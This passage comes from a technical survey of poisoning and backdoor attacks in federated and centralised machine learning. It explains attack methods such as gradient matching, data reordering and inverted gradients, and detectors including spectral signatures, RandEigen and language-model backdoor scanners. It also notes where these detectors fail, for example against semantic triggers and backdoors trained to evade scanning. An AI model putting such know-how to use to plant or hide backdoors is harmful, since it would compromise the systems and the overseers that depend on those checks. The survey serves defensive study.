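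Setting n to 1 and f to 0 gives the formula for centralised training, where only the second term remains. If an operator pooled the data of equally large clients and ignored where each example came from, the variation between examples would include the differences between clients, so σ² + ζ² would replace σ². An attacker who could corrupt any 10 per cent of the pool could then cause an error of order 0.5 in the first two columns of the table, more than in either federated case. An operator who records the source of each example could avoid this by treating the sources as separate clients. By this measure, pooling data doesn't make poisoning less harmful, though it gives the operator more ways to look for it.

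These results cover only untargeted attacks and losses that satisfy the condition on μ, which some non-convex losses do. They don't rule out that false updates make backdoor attacks more effective. In the next-word prediction tests by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, data poisoning needed at least 50 times as many clients as model replacement.

### A gap on unseen data

A model with a low training error can still do badly on new inputs. Its loss on new data exceeds the best achievable loss by at most the training error plus the generalisation gap, the difference between its average loss on new data and its loss on the training data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) proved in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* that Byzantine clients can widen this gap more than data poisoners can.

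The proof relies on stability. Suppose one honest client replaces a single training example and the server trains the model again. Stability measures the largest change this can cause in the model's expected loss on any input. If no single example matters much, the model can't have adapted closely to its training set, so it should do about as well on new data as on the training data. The expected generalisation gap is therefore never larger than this measure.

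With f corrupted clients out of n, the attack adds instability in proportion to

- f / (n − f) under data poisoning
- at least √(f / (n − 2f)) under Byzantine attack, if f is at least a third of n

Both terms omit constant factors and are multiplied by the learning rate, the number of rounds and the square of the largest possible gradient. With four of ten clients corrupted, the first term is 4/6, or 0.67, and the second is √(4/2), or 1.41, so Byzantine clients are about twice as harmful by this measure. The difference grows as the number of corrupted clients approaches half the total. With 49 of 100 corrupted, the terms are 0.96 and 4.95.

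### Why it helps to react

The Byzantine client in the proof does two things that a poisoner cannot. It sends a larger gradient than any real example could produce, and it changes its behaviour in response to what it sees during training.

The server in the proof uses smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging (SMEA), which finds the n − f updates that vary least among themselves and averages them. Suppose four of ten clients are Byzantine, the model has one weight, and every example's gradient lies between −1 and 1. Three honest clients send 1 and three send −1, so the honest mean is 0. All four Byzantine clients send 2.06. The six updates that vary least are the four false ones and two of the honest 1s, with a variance of 0.25, compared with 1 for the six honest updates. SMEA therefore averages these six and gets 1.71, which is larger than the maximum of 1 that real data could produce.

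The Byzantine clients, which can see all communication in this model of attack, also watch one of the honest clients that sends 1. If that client had a slightly different example, its gradient would be a little below 1. The Byzantine clients would detect this and send an enormous number instead. SMEA would then discard their updates and average the six honest ones, which almost cancel. Two training runs that differ in one honest example would therefore move apart by about 1.71 times the learning rate in every round. At a learning rate of 0.1, they would be about 17 apart after 100 rounds.

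A poisoner must choose a dataset before training starts and so can't react in this way. Poisoned data can still make SMEA unstable, because a small change in one honest gradient may change which clients the rule selects. But at most f of the n − f selected clients can change, and each of them sends a gradient that some allowed example could have produced. These limits give the smaller term, f/(n − f).

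### How the two results fit together

The 2024 result is about how well the server can estimate the right direction in each round, and poisoners can spoil that estimate as badly as Byzantine clients can. The 2026 result is about how strongly the finished model depends on individual training examples, and the attackers' ability to react affects that dependence. A robust server may therefore reach a similar training error under both kinds of attack but produce a model that does worse on new inputs under a Byzantine attack.

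The two papers also assume different data. Boudou and colleagues note that Farhadkhani and colleagues let honest clients draw fresh examples each round, and that in this setting the two kinds of attack lead to comparable loss even on new data. The gap between the attacks appears when clients reuse a fixed dataset. Hospitals with limited records are closer to this case than phones that generate new text every day.

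Boudou and colleagues prove the gap only for convex losses, clients that take one gradient step per round, and a server that uses SMEA. The attackers must also make up at least a third of all clients, so a consortium of ten would need four dishonest members. For non-convex losses, the paper gives only upper limits on the harm. These limits differ in the same way, but they do not prove that the worst cases occur.

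When fewer than a third of clients are corrupted, it is uncertain whether Byzantine attacks are worse than data poisoning by more than a constant factor. Boudou and colleagues' strongest lower bound for this case is f/(n − 2f), and they conjecture that the true value is of this order for ordinary gradient descent with SMEA. With two corrupted clients in ten, this would be 0.33, compared with 0.25 for poisoning. They also simulated 15 clients with one example each, in a problem built to match the proof, and varied the number of corrupted clients from one to seven. The Byzantine attack caused a larger generalisation gap than poisoning every time. This shows that Byzantine attacks can do more harm than poisoning even with few attackers, but it is weak evidence about real datasets.

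Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a client prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A client would commit to a dataset before training and then prove that each update came from that dataset. The client could no longer invent updates or change its data halfway through, which would limit a Byzantine client to data poisoning. The proofs would not show whether the data were true.

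### Data that imitate a chosen gradient

An outsider in centralised training has access to some of the data but not to the updates. To produce the gradient they want, they need examples that will yield it when the operator trains on them.

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, achieved this with a method called gradient matching. Their attacker wants the finished model to mislabel one particular picture, for example to call a certain otter a dog. The attacker makes tiny changes to correctly labelled pictures of dogs, so that training on them moves the weights in the same direction as training on the otter labelled "dog" would. Adding the mislabelled otter itself to the training data would also work, but anyone who checked the labels would notice.

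Let g be the gradient for the mislabelled otter and p the sum of the gradients for the altered dog pictures. The attacker takes an ordinary trained model, keeps its weights fixed, and adjusts the pixels to maximise

(g · p) / (‖g‖ ‖p‖)

This quantity is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It ignores length, so (3, 4) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 1 although the first is five times as long. Geiping and colleagues match only the direction because the length of gradients changes so much during training that no fixed set of pictures could match it throughout. They also prove that each ordinary training step lowers the loss on the attacker's goal as well, as long as the directions stay sufficiently aligned and the steps are small enough.

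The attack worked on a network trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. The attacker altered 0.1 per cent of the training images and changed no colour value by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They knew the network's design and had their own trained model, but didn't know the victim's starting weights, batch order, or random crops and flips. To compensate, the attacker applied random crops and flips while adjusting the pixels, and started over several times to find the best result.

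Gradient matching achieves the same goal as the sandal experiment by Bhagoji and colleagues, but the attacker does not need to manipulate any updates and can prepare all the data in advance.

### Changing only the order

An attacker can also influence the gradients without altering any examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues changed only the order of a model's training data.

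The order of batches matters because each training step starts from where the last one ended. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.5. Batch A has the gradient w − 1, which pulls the weight towards 1, and batch B has the gradient w + 1, which pulls it towards −1. If A comes first, the weight moves to 0.5 and then to −0.25. If B comes first, it ends at +0.25. Random ordering evens out such effects over time, but an attacker can arrange the data so that the effects add up.

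In these experiments, the attacker observes the data during the first pass and trains their own small model on it. After that, they use this model's losses to sort the data, for example from easy to hard. They can either reorder whole batches or move individual examples between batches. The table shows test accuracy, with ranges covering four ways of sorting.

| Dataset | No attack | Whole batches rearranged | Examples moved between batches |
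|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AGNews | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

These figures are for the version of each model with the lowest test loss. When the attacker moved examples between batches, that version came from the first pass, before the attack had begun. On the two image datasets, accuracy was close to random guessing in almost all later passes. Rearranging whole batches, the weaker attack, did no harm on the news articles.

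Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only clean data. The attacker calculates the gradient that mislabelled pictures containing the trigger would produce, draws 300 random batches of ordinary pictures, and picks the batch whose gradient is closest to it. On CIFAR-10, a trigger pattern spread over the whole image had an average success rate of 91 per cent when the attacker could see the model's weights, compared with more than 99 per cent using poisoned pictures. Without access to the weights, the best average was 68 per cent. A less conspicuous trigger made of white lines reached 34 per cent with access and 18 per cent without, while an unattacked model gave the attacker's label about 11 per cent of the time.

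This attack requires no prior knowledge of the dataset, but it does require access to the training system. The attacker's code could run in the storage system, the operating system or the program that draws random batches. Someone who only publishes web pages lacks this access, so the threat comes from an insider, an intruder or a compromised software supplier. A malicious client in federated learning already controls the order of its own examples.

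### Data poisoning with a Byzantine client's knowledge

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) studies a data poisoner who knows the current model, as a Byzantine client does, but cannot send arbitrary updates. At each step, the attacker computes a harmful gradient and then searches for images that produce a similar one. The search adapts gradient inversion, a technique for reconstructing private training data from the updates that clients send.

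There may be no image that produces the gradient the attacker wants. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while the main network in the experiments had 1.6 million weights, so images can produce only a small part of all possible gradients. The attacker therefore has to use the image whose gradient is closest to the one wanted.

Bouaziz and colleagues tried three harmful gradients. One reverses the direction of training, one stalls it, and the third is a version of *A Little Is Enough*, which stays within the normal spread of honest gradients. For this third gradient, the table compares sending false gradients with poisoning images. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, adjusts each weight's step size according to the size of its recent gradients.

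| Training method | Share of false inputs | False gradients | Poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, plain mean | 1% | Random guessing | Training collapsed in three of four runs |
| Gradient descent, Multi-Krum | 5% | 15.0% accuracy | Large loss of accuracy |
| Adam, plain mean | 1% | Random guessing | 66.3% accuracy, compared with 67.1% without an attack |

Poisoned data alone can therefore ruin a neural network, which earlier work had achieved only with false gradients or in convex problems. But poisoning data is less reliable than sending false gradients. At a share of 1 per cent, the other two harmful gradients also reduced the model to random guessing under a plain mean when the attacker sent them directly, but they slowed training slightly at most when converted into images. None of the image attacks made the network useless when it was trained with Adam. With 20 per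 cent of the inputs poisoned, its best accuracy still reached 61 to 63 per cent, though this took 17 to 34 passes through the data instead of 4. Attacks on a small vision transformer, a more modern type of network, were much less successful and needed more poisoned data.

The comparison suggests that much of a Byzantine client's advantage comes from what it knows, and the rest from being free to send any update. The poisoner in these tests knew the current weights, the training method and the aggregation rule, had similar data, and could insert fresh images at every step. Someone who posts pictures online has almost none of these advantages.

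A federated client does have this knowledge, but it can usually falsify its update directly, so it doesn't need to search for images. Inverted gradients become useful when a client has to compute its update honestly but can still choose new data in every round. A system that made clients commit to a dataset in advance would prevent this attack too. Google's newer design, in which phones upload their data only once, would also prevent it if the attacker could not keep adding phones during training.

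## How hard each attack is to detect

Poisoned data can do much of what false updates do, so the comparison between federated and centralised learning also depends on what a defender can see. A central operator can read the training data, while a federated server can see individual updates unless secure aggregation hides them. Both can test the finished model.

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacks it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases it flags by mistake. False alarms matter most where attackers are rare. Suppose a filter catches 90 per cent of malicious phones and wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest ones. In a Gboard round of 6,500 phones, 0.01 per cent of them malicious, it would flag about 65 honest phones every round and a malicious one roughly every second round. Ignoring 65 phones does little harm, but a flag alone doesn't justify banning a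 phone's owner. A consortium of ten hospitals that wrongly excludes one loses a tenth of its members. A central operator can tolerate more mistakes, because discarding 1 per cent of a corpus of 5.5 trillion tokens still leaves more than 5.4 trillion.

### Searching the training data

The usual filters check only a document's form, so poison written in ordinary prose can pass through them. Two methods from 2018 instead examine how a trained network responds to the training examples.

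Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use a side effect of learning. Because a network comes to respond strongly to a trigger, poisoned examples look different inside it from clean examples with the same label. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on all the data, including any poison.
2. Run the examples with one label through the network and record the values in a late layer. These values form the example's representation, R(x).
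3. Subtract the label's average representation, R̄, and find v, the direction in which the results vary most.
4. Give each example the score ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the most poisoned examples the operator thinks there could be.
6. Do the same for every other label, then train a new network on the remaining data.

Suppose 95 clean examples lie at 0 along v and five poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.5, so the clean examples score 0.25 and the poisoned ones 90.25.

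On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training pictures per class, 250 mislabelled pictures were enough for a backdoor that worked on more than 90 per cent of test pictures. After Tran and colleagues used their detection method to remove suspect pictures and retrained the network, it made the attacker's mistake about as often as one trained on clean data. If the operator allows for 250 poisoned pictures in any class, the method removes 375 from each of the ten. At least 3,500 of those 3,750 pictures are clean, a false-alarm rate of 7 per cent. The method failed when they applied it to the raw pixels, so the operator has to train the poisoned network first.

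Tran and colleagues also prove when the method must work. If a share ε of the examples with a label is poisoned, it is enough that

‖μ_clean − μ_poison‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

where the two μs are the average representations and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of each group in any direction. At a poison rate of 5 per cent, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.1 per cent, the distance rises to 77σ. The condition is stricter than necessary, but it suggests why a few poisoned examples are harder to find than many. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of program code, where every attack it tested succeeded completely at a poison rate of 1 per cent.

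Activation clustering, the other method, comes from Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*. It also begins with a network trained on the suspect data. For each label, the operator records the values in the last hidden layer, compresses them to a few dimensions, and divides the examples into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups points around a set number of centres. Because k-means always produces two clusters, even from clean data, the operator needs a way to tell whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues propose three:

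- Train another network without the suspect cluster and use it to classify that cluster. If it reads most of the supposed speed limit signs as stop signs, the labels are probably false.
- Compare sizes. Clean data tended to split into roughly equal halves, while poison formed a small cluster of its own.
- Compute the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a score above 0.10 to 0.15 as suspicious.

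In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, k-means separated poisoned from legitimate examples more than 99 per cent of the time. An operator can also average the pictures in a cluster and look at the result, which may show a stop sign with a sticky note on it.

Both methods struggle when the network treats poisoned examples much like the rest of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) poisoned a class with pictures that looked like they belonged to it and didn't show the trigger. It then ran spectral signatures on 800 pictures, 100 of them poisoned, with the class to check already specified. The method flagged about 135 pictures in each test, but in most tests none of them was poisoned. In the best case it found almost half of the poisoned pictures.

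Clustering has similar trouble with subtle triggers, such as a single altered pixel in CIFAR-10 pictures (*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, 2021). It can also raise false alarms. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested silhouette scores on triggers that happen to work on models nobody has attacked. The scores for sets with and without triggered pictures overlapped, and many clean sets scored higher than sets with triggers.

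Both methods are also harder to apply to pretraining text, because they compare examples that share a label and web pages have no labels. An operator could group pages by topic instead, but the poison might be spread over many topics. Being able to read all the data therefore helps less with language models than with the image classifiers on which researchers developed these methods.

### Screening clients' updates

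A federated server can apply similar ideas to updates. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean compare the updates from a single round. Other defences try to identify the malicious clients.

Clustering defences assume that honest updates form the main group. Some use k-means to split the updates into two clusters and keep the larger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnCAgg* that this discards honest updates in any round without an attacker, and keeps malicious ones if attackers are in the majority. FLAME, a better-known defence, uses HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need to be told how many there are. But honest updates may be scattered while colluding clients send nearly identical ones, so the densest group can be the malicious one.

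FLDetector checks whether a client is consistent over time. As the shared model changes, an honest client's gradient should change in a predictable way. The server predicts it as

predicted gᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + Hₜ(wₜ − wₜ₋₁)

where gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ is client i's previous gradient, wₜ − wₜ₋₁ is the change in the model, and Hₜ is an estimate of how quickly gradients change as the weights move. Suppose a model has one weight, the client last sent 1.0, H is 2 and the weight has fallen by 0.1. The prediction is 0.8. A client that sends 0.75 is consistent, while one that sends −3 is not. The server averages the errors over several rounds and flags clients whose errors are unusually large.

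This check needs a history of each participant's behaviour, so it suits a hospital in a consortium better than a phone that takes part only twice. It also assumes that attackers behave erratically, which makes PoisonedFL harder to detect because it pushes in the same direction throughout training.

FLTrust needs no history. It compares each update with g₀, the one that the server computes from its own clean data, and gives client i the trust score

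max(0, (gᵢ · g₀) / (‖gᵢ‖ ‖g₀‖))

which is the cosine similarity between the two updates, with negative values set to zero. The server then scales each client's update to the length of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust. Suppose g₀ is (1, 0). A client that sends (0.8, 0.6) has a trust score of 0.8. One that sends (−59, 0) has a score of zero, and its size no longer matters. But a client that sends (0, 1) also scores zero, although it may be an honest hospital whose patients have a disease missing from the server's data.

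In recent tests, how well these defences worked depended heavily on the attack. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, tested seven of them, including FLTrust, FLAME, Multi-Krum and the median, against a narrow backdoor on CIFAR-10. The backdoor made the model misclassify planes with a trigger as horses but did not affect other classes. A fifth of the clients were malicious and the poison rate was 1.25 per cent. Syros and colleagues chose ten training configurations in which the backdoor succeeded on 86 to 97 per cent of inputs without a defence. None of the seven defences stopped the backdoor in all ten configurations. FLTrust failed because the malicious updates deviated so little from the expected direction, and FLAME worked in only some configurations. Their own defence, also called DROP, cut the average attack success rate to 1.93 per cent.

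Untargeted attacks are easier to limit. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) present CRAFT, a method in which the server compresses each update and measures how much it changes. Compression may affect false updates differently from honest ones. They tested CRAFT against six attacks on three datasets, with nine of 25 clients malicious and all clients holding similar data. It had the highest accuracy in seven of the 18 combinations and came within 1.7 points of the best method in the rest.

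Shome and Eiers argue that an attacker faces a trade-off, because an update too small to stand out is also less likely to do harm. This is a good argument for a single round, but small shifts in the same direction add up over many rounds. It is also harder to apply to backdoors, which need to change the model's behaviour only on rare inputs.

*How Robust Are Language Models against Backdoors in Federated Learning?* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on two older language models, BERT and GPT-2. Screening out suspicious updates worked consistently better than adding noise, but took much more computation. Detection rates can be high when the server knows how many malicious updates to expect, as it did when using Multi-Krum in the BackFed benchmark.

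### Honest clients that look malicious

Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026) note in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* that honest updates may already be outliers when clients' data differ widely. If the server loosens its filter to keep unusual clients, malicious updates can also pass more easily. If it tightens the filter, it may repeatedly exclude the same client, such as a small hospital, and the finished model will work worse for that hospital's patients. Overall accuracy may hardly change, so others might not notice.

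EnCAgg tries to recover such clients. The server starts with at least two clients known to be honest and uses the distance between their updates to decide how close other updates must be to count as neighbours. After a first round of clustering, a small network generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group, and the server clusters again with these included. An isolated honest update may now connect to the group through the artificial ones, while a more distant false update should not. However, someone has to vouch for the known honest clients, which is plausible for a few hospitals but harder for anonymous phones.

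Attackers can also behave honestly in some rounds. Zhang and colleagues consider clients that do this partly to earn trust, deciding each round whether to send a malicious update. A server configured for a fixed share of malicious updates will discard honest updates in some rounds and accept malicious ones in others.

### What secure aggregation hides

All the filters described so far need to see individual updates. With secure aggregation, the server learns only their sum, so it can't measure the distance between two clients' updates, compare a client's update with its earlier ones, or compute a trust score for each client. It can still examine the sum and test the new model on any data it has. Both checks would reveal an enormous update, and the server could reject the round. But it wouldn't know which client was responsible, so one malicious client could force it to reject round after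 round.

A server could run the protocol in small groups and compare the group sums. With groups of ten, a false update makes up a tenth of what the server inspects, so a modest one is much harder to spot. If the server rejects the group, it also loses nine honest updates. Smaller groups make detection easier but protect privacy less.

Cryptographic proofs that an update stays within a size limit would help only partly, because a small update can still be malicious. The sealed hardware in Google's newer design could in principle run a full filter without revealing individual gradients to the operator.

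### One filter in both settings

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, tested the same filter on federated and centralised training. The filter, RandEigen, rests on the same observation as spectral signatures. If false gradients are to shift the average far, they must pull together in some direction, and this increases the variance in that direction. RandEigen works as follows:

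1. Use a random projection to compress each gradient to a much shorter list of numbers that roughly preserves the distances between gradients.
2. Find the direction in which the compressed gradients vary most.
3. Measure how far each gradient lies from the average in that direction. Remove each one with a probability equal to its distance divided by the largest distance.
4. Repeat until the variance stops changing, or until the filter reaches a limit on rounds or removals. Then average the remaining original gradients.

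In the earlier example, nine honest clients sent gradients between 0.5 and 1.6, and one attacker sent −59. The average is −5, so the false gradient is 54 away and the filter is certain to remove it. The honest gradients are between 5.5 and 6.6 away, and each has a 10 to 12 per cent chance of being removed. The outcome is worse when three attackers send 0.5 alongside seven honest clients. The average is then 0.85, and the gradient furthest from it is the honest 1.6. The filter is certain to remove that gradient first, while each attacker's gradient has only a 47 per cent chance of being removed.

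The centralised tests used MNIST and two kinds of data poisoning, gradient matching and a subpopulation attack. Geiping and colleagues used gradient matching to make a model misclassify a chosen picture. A subpopulation attack makes the model misclassify a particular group of inputs.

| Centralised attack | Attack success rate, no defence | With RandEigen | Accuracy, no defence | With RandEigen |
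|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 87.0% | 4.2% | 94.0% | 93.1% |
| Subpopulation attack | 93.0% | 3.1% | 92.7% | 92.5% |

The filter could find the poisoned examples because their gradients stood out from those of clean examples, even though the attacker could not control the gradients directly.

In the federated tests, 20 of 100 clients were malicious. On MNIST, RandEigen cut the success rate of a targeted attack from 100 to 10 per cent. Against HiDRA, an untargeted attack designed to defeat this family of filters, RandEigen kept accuracy at 93.4 per cent, while accuracy with two older filters fell to about 10 per cent, no better than guessing. This is partly because the older filters are too slow to handle a whole gradient, so they split it into blocks of 1,000 numbers and check each block separately, which HiDRA exploits. They took about 37 seconds per training step, compared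 with 2.5 for RandEigen. In a test on BERT with 20 clients, RandEigen cut a backdoor's success rate from 100 to 6.6 per cent. Without an attack, it reduced accuracy by less than 2 per cent in every test.

These results suggest that detecting an attack through its gradients can work about as well in either setting. They are less informative about large models, because a central operator would need separate gradients for individual examples or small groups, and one gradient for a model with 32 billion weights takes 64 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Unlike HiDRA, the centralised attacks were not designed to evade the filter.

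The guarantee is loose, too. It limits the error in the average to √20(2/ε + 2) times the natural spread of honest gradients, where ε is the malicious share. At the largest share the proof covers, one twelfth, this is about 116 times the spread. The limit doesn't grow with the size of the model, which improves on the median, but the good results come from the experiments, not the proof. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that the filter may miss attacks that barely shift the average at any step.

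### Scanning the finished model

Scanning the finished model doesn't require the training data or the clients' updates, so secure aggregation doesn't interfere with it. In federated learning, every client has the model's weights and could run the scan itself.

Some fine-tuning attacks are easy to find by testing the model. A model that has lost its safety training will answer harmful requests from anyone, including a tester. A backdoor is harder to find because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

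Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, reconstructs triggers in image classifiers. For each label, it searches for the smallest patch that makes the model give that label to every picture. A backdoored label needs a much smaller patch than an ordinary one, because something close to the attacker's trigger is enough. Suppose nine labels need patches of size 50, 52, 55, 58, 60, 61, 63, 65 and 68, and the tenth needs one of 12. The median is 59, and the median distance from it is 5. The method multiplies that distance by 1.4826, a standard correction that makes it comparable to a standard deviation, to get 7.4. The tenth label's patch size is 47 below the median, which is 6.3 times 7.4 and well above the usual threshold of 2.

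The method assumes that the trigger is a small pattern, so it does little to detect triggers that are natural features, such as an airline's colours. It can also raise false alarms, since unpoisoned models often have small patterns that fool them.

Language models are much harder to search. Trigger reconstruction doesn't scale well to vocabularies that often exceed 32,000 tokens, according to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. A trigger of five tokens would have more than 10²² possibilities. The researchers, who work at Microsoft, avoid this search by getting the model to reveal its own poisoned training data:

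1. They give the model only the marker that comes before a user's message and let it continue. With 510 different settings for generating text, it often repeats memorised training examples, and it repeats poisoned ones more accurately than clean ones.
2. They look for strings that recur in the output.
3. They put each candidate before a few ordinary questions and look for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the candidate when it processes the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer differs from the usual one.
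4. They take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because backdoors often respond to part of it. In one small model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed sentence (88 per cent) and five of six that made the model write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25 per cent chance of passing them all.

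They also tested two rival scanners. BAIT tries to reconstruct the malicious output instead of the trigger, and ICLScan tests how easily a model picks up a new backdoor from its prompt. The table gives detection rates in per cent for the fixed-sentence backdoors.

| Model | Poisoned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million weights | 6 | Did not finish | 67 | 83 |
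| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43 | 0 | 67 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92 | 33 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77 | 42 | 83 |

ICLScan did this poorly even though the researchers specified the backdoor's behaviour for it. The BAIT figures don't correspond to whole numbers out of six or twelve, so they may include a clean model in each group.

The scanner assumes little about the trigger, but its last step requires some idea of the behaviour the trigger causes. It uses one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, and would need others for other kinds of harm. All the backdoors tested came from fine-tuning, so the tests don't show whether a model would repeat a few hundred poisoned documents from a huge pretraining corpus. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore near misses, which would make partial triggers less useful.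 Microsoft recommends the scanner as one of several layers of protection and notes that it can't examine models available only through an online service.

Triggers defined by meaning are a bigger gap. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with a fictional world such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. This tested only the idea behind the scanner's first step, but such a trigger also has no fixed string for the scanner to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew the malicious behaviour, tried to reconstruct such triggers from a model's internal values. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic cases.

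Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, finds triggers without running the model, by using a statistic computed from the fine-tuned weights to rank every token in the vocabulary. The top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, on two models with about 350 million weights each. The method failed on eight models trained to evade detection by it. Their weights still contained evidence of the trigger, but the rule for combining that evidence ranked other tokens first.

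A developer can also watch for a backdoor while the model is in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes work at Anthropic in which a simple classifier used a model's internal values to recognise triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99 per cent, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. The classifier needed no examples of the trigger, but it can detect a backdoor only when someone uses it. The researchers also planted these backdoors themselves, and they may be easier to recognise than an attacker's.

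### Tracing the source and repairing the model

Recovering a trigger helps a central operator more than a federated server. The operator can search the corpus for documents that contain the trigger and see which websites they came from. This fails if the poisoned documents don't contain the trigger, as in *Winter Soldier*. A federated server can't search its clients' data, and an honest client may not want to search its own data for the server.

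The server can instead keep past updates and test which of them strengthen the backdoor. For a model with 10 million weights at four bytes each, an update is 40 megabytes. Ten hospitals over 500 rounds would produce 200 gigabytes, which is easy to store. A Gboard-sized run of 3,000 rounds with 6,500 phones in each would produce 780 terabytes. Storing updates also weakens the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect. It isn't possible with secure aggregation, because the server can't see individual updates.

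The defence DROP keeps a reputation for each client. Every round, it groups the updates by distance and counts how often each client falls into a suspicious group, then gives clients that do so repeatedly less influence. Being flagged repeatedly doesn't prove that a client is malicious, particularly where clients have unusual data. Syros and colleagues found that most defences struggled to give complete protection when clients' data differed and the task was complex.

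The surest repair is to remove the poison and retrain from scratch. A central operator who has found the poisoned documents can do this, but for a model like the larger Olmo 3 it would mean repeating weeks of training. Restarting from a saved copy of the model saves time only if the poison entered late in training. A federated server that has identified a malicious client can also return to an earlier model, but the other clients must then take part again, and some phones may no longer be available.

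DROP repairs the shared model without reverting to an earlier version. It uses knowledge distillation, which trains one model to imitate the outputs of others. The server generates artificial inputs, runs them through the models of clients it has classified as honest, and trains the shared model to match their outputs. This should weaken a backdoor that most of those models don't have.

Ordinary safety training is a poor way to remove backdoors from language models. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training (training a model on inputs that provoke bad behaviour) made backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a specialised version, which disturbs the model's internal numerical values and trains it to behave well anyway, improved backdoor removal in the tested models without knowledge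 of the trigger. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which a developer can then use to remove or block the backdoor.

### Signs and blind spots

| Attack | Setting | Visible sign | Best detector | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Byzantine client | Centralised | A machine's gradient doesn't match a second calculation | Repeating the batch on another machine | Steps that nobody repeats |
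| Byzantine client | Federated | An update points away from the server's own | FLTrust, if the server has representative clean data | Small, steady shifts; any update under secure aggregation |
| Gradient manipulation | Centralised | Some examples' gradients pull together | RandEigen, so far tested only on small models | Poison that barely shifts any one step |
| Gradient manipulation | Federated | Several clients' updates pull together | RandEigen | False updates within the honest spread |
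| Backdoor | Centralised | Poison forms a separate group within its label; a language model repeats the trigger | Spectral signatures or activation clustering for labelled data; Microsoft's scanner for language models | Poison that resembles its class; triggers defined by meaning |
| Backdoor | Federated | Slightly unusual updates over many rounds | DROP, plus a scan of the finished model | Clients with very different data |
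| Fine-tuning attack | Centralised | The model stops refusing, or its weights show traces of a trigger | Tests with harmful requests; Microsoft's scanner for backdoors | Backdoors trained to avoid the scanner |
| Fine-tuning attack | Federated | A recognisable pattern in a client's LoRA adapter | Safe-FedLLM | Harmful data unlike the examples that trained the probe |

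## How the configuration changes the damage

Most poisoning experiments cover only federated or only centralised training. The A3FL backdoor succeeded on 97 per cent of inputs in a federated test, and the agent backdoor of Hu and colleagues succeeded on 51 per cent in a centralised one. But the A3FL test used small images and an attacker who controlled a tenth of the clients, while the other used a language model and poisoned a thousandth of its training text. Either difference could affect the success rate more than the setting does. Running the same attack in both settings would be a fairer test.

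### One backdoor, two settings

Such comparisons appear to be rare, particularly in peer-reviewed work. Lee and colleagues tested one filter in both settings, but against different attacks. The closest match is *Evaluating Backdoor Attacks Over Centralized and Distributed Medical Image Processing* (Coduri, 2025), a small master's study from the Politecnico di Torino. Coduri trained networks to sort brain scans into three kinds of tumour and a "no tumour" class. The trigger was a white 4-by-4-pixel square, and the attacker wanted the networks to classify every scan containing it as "no tumour".

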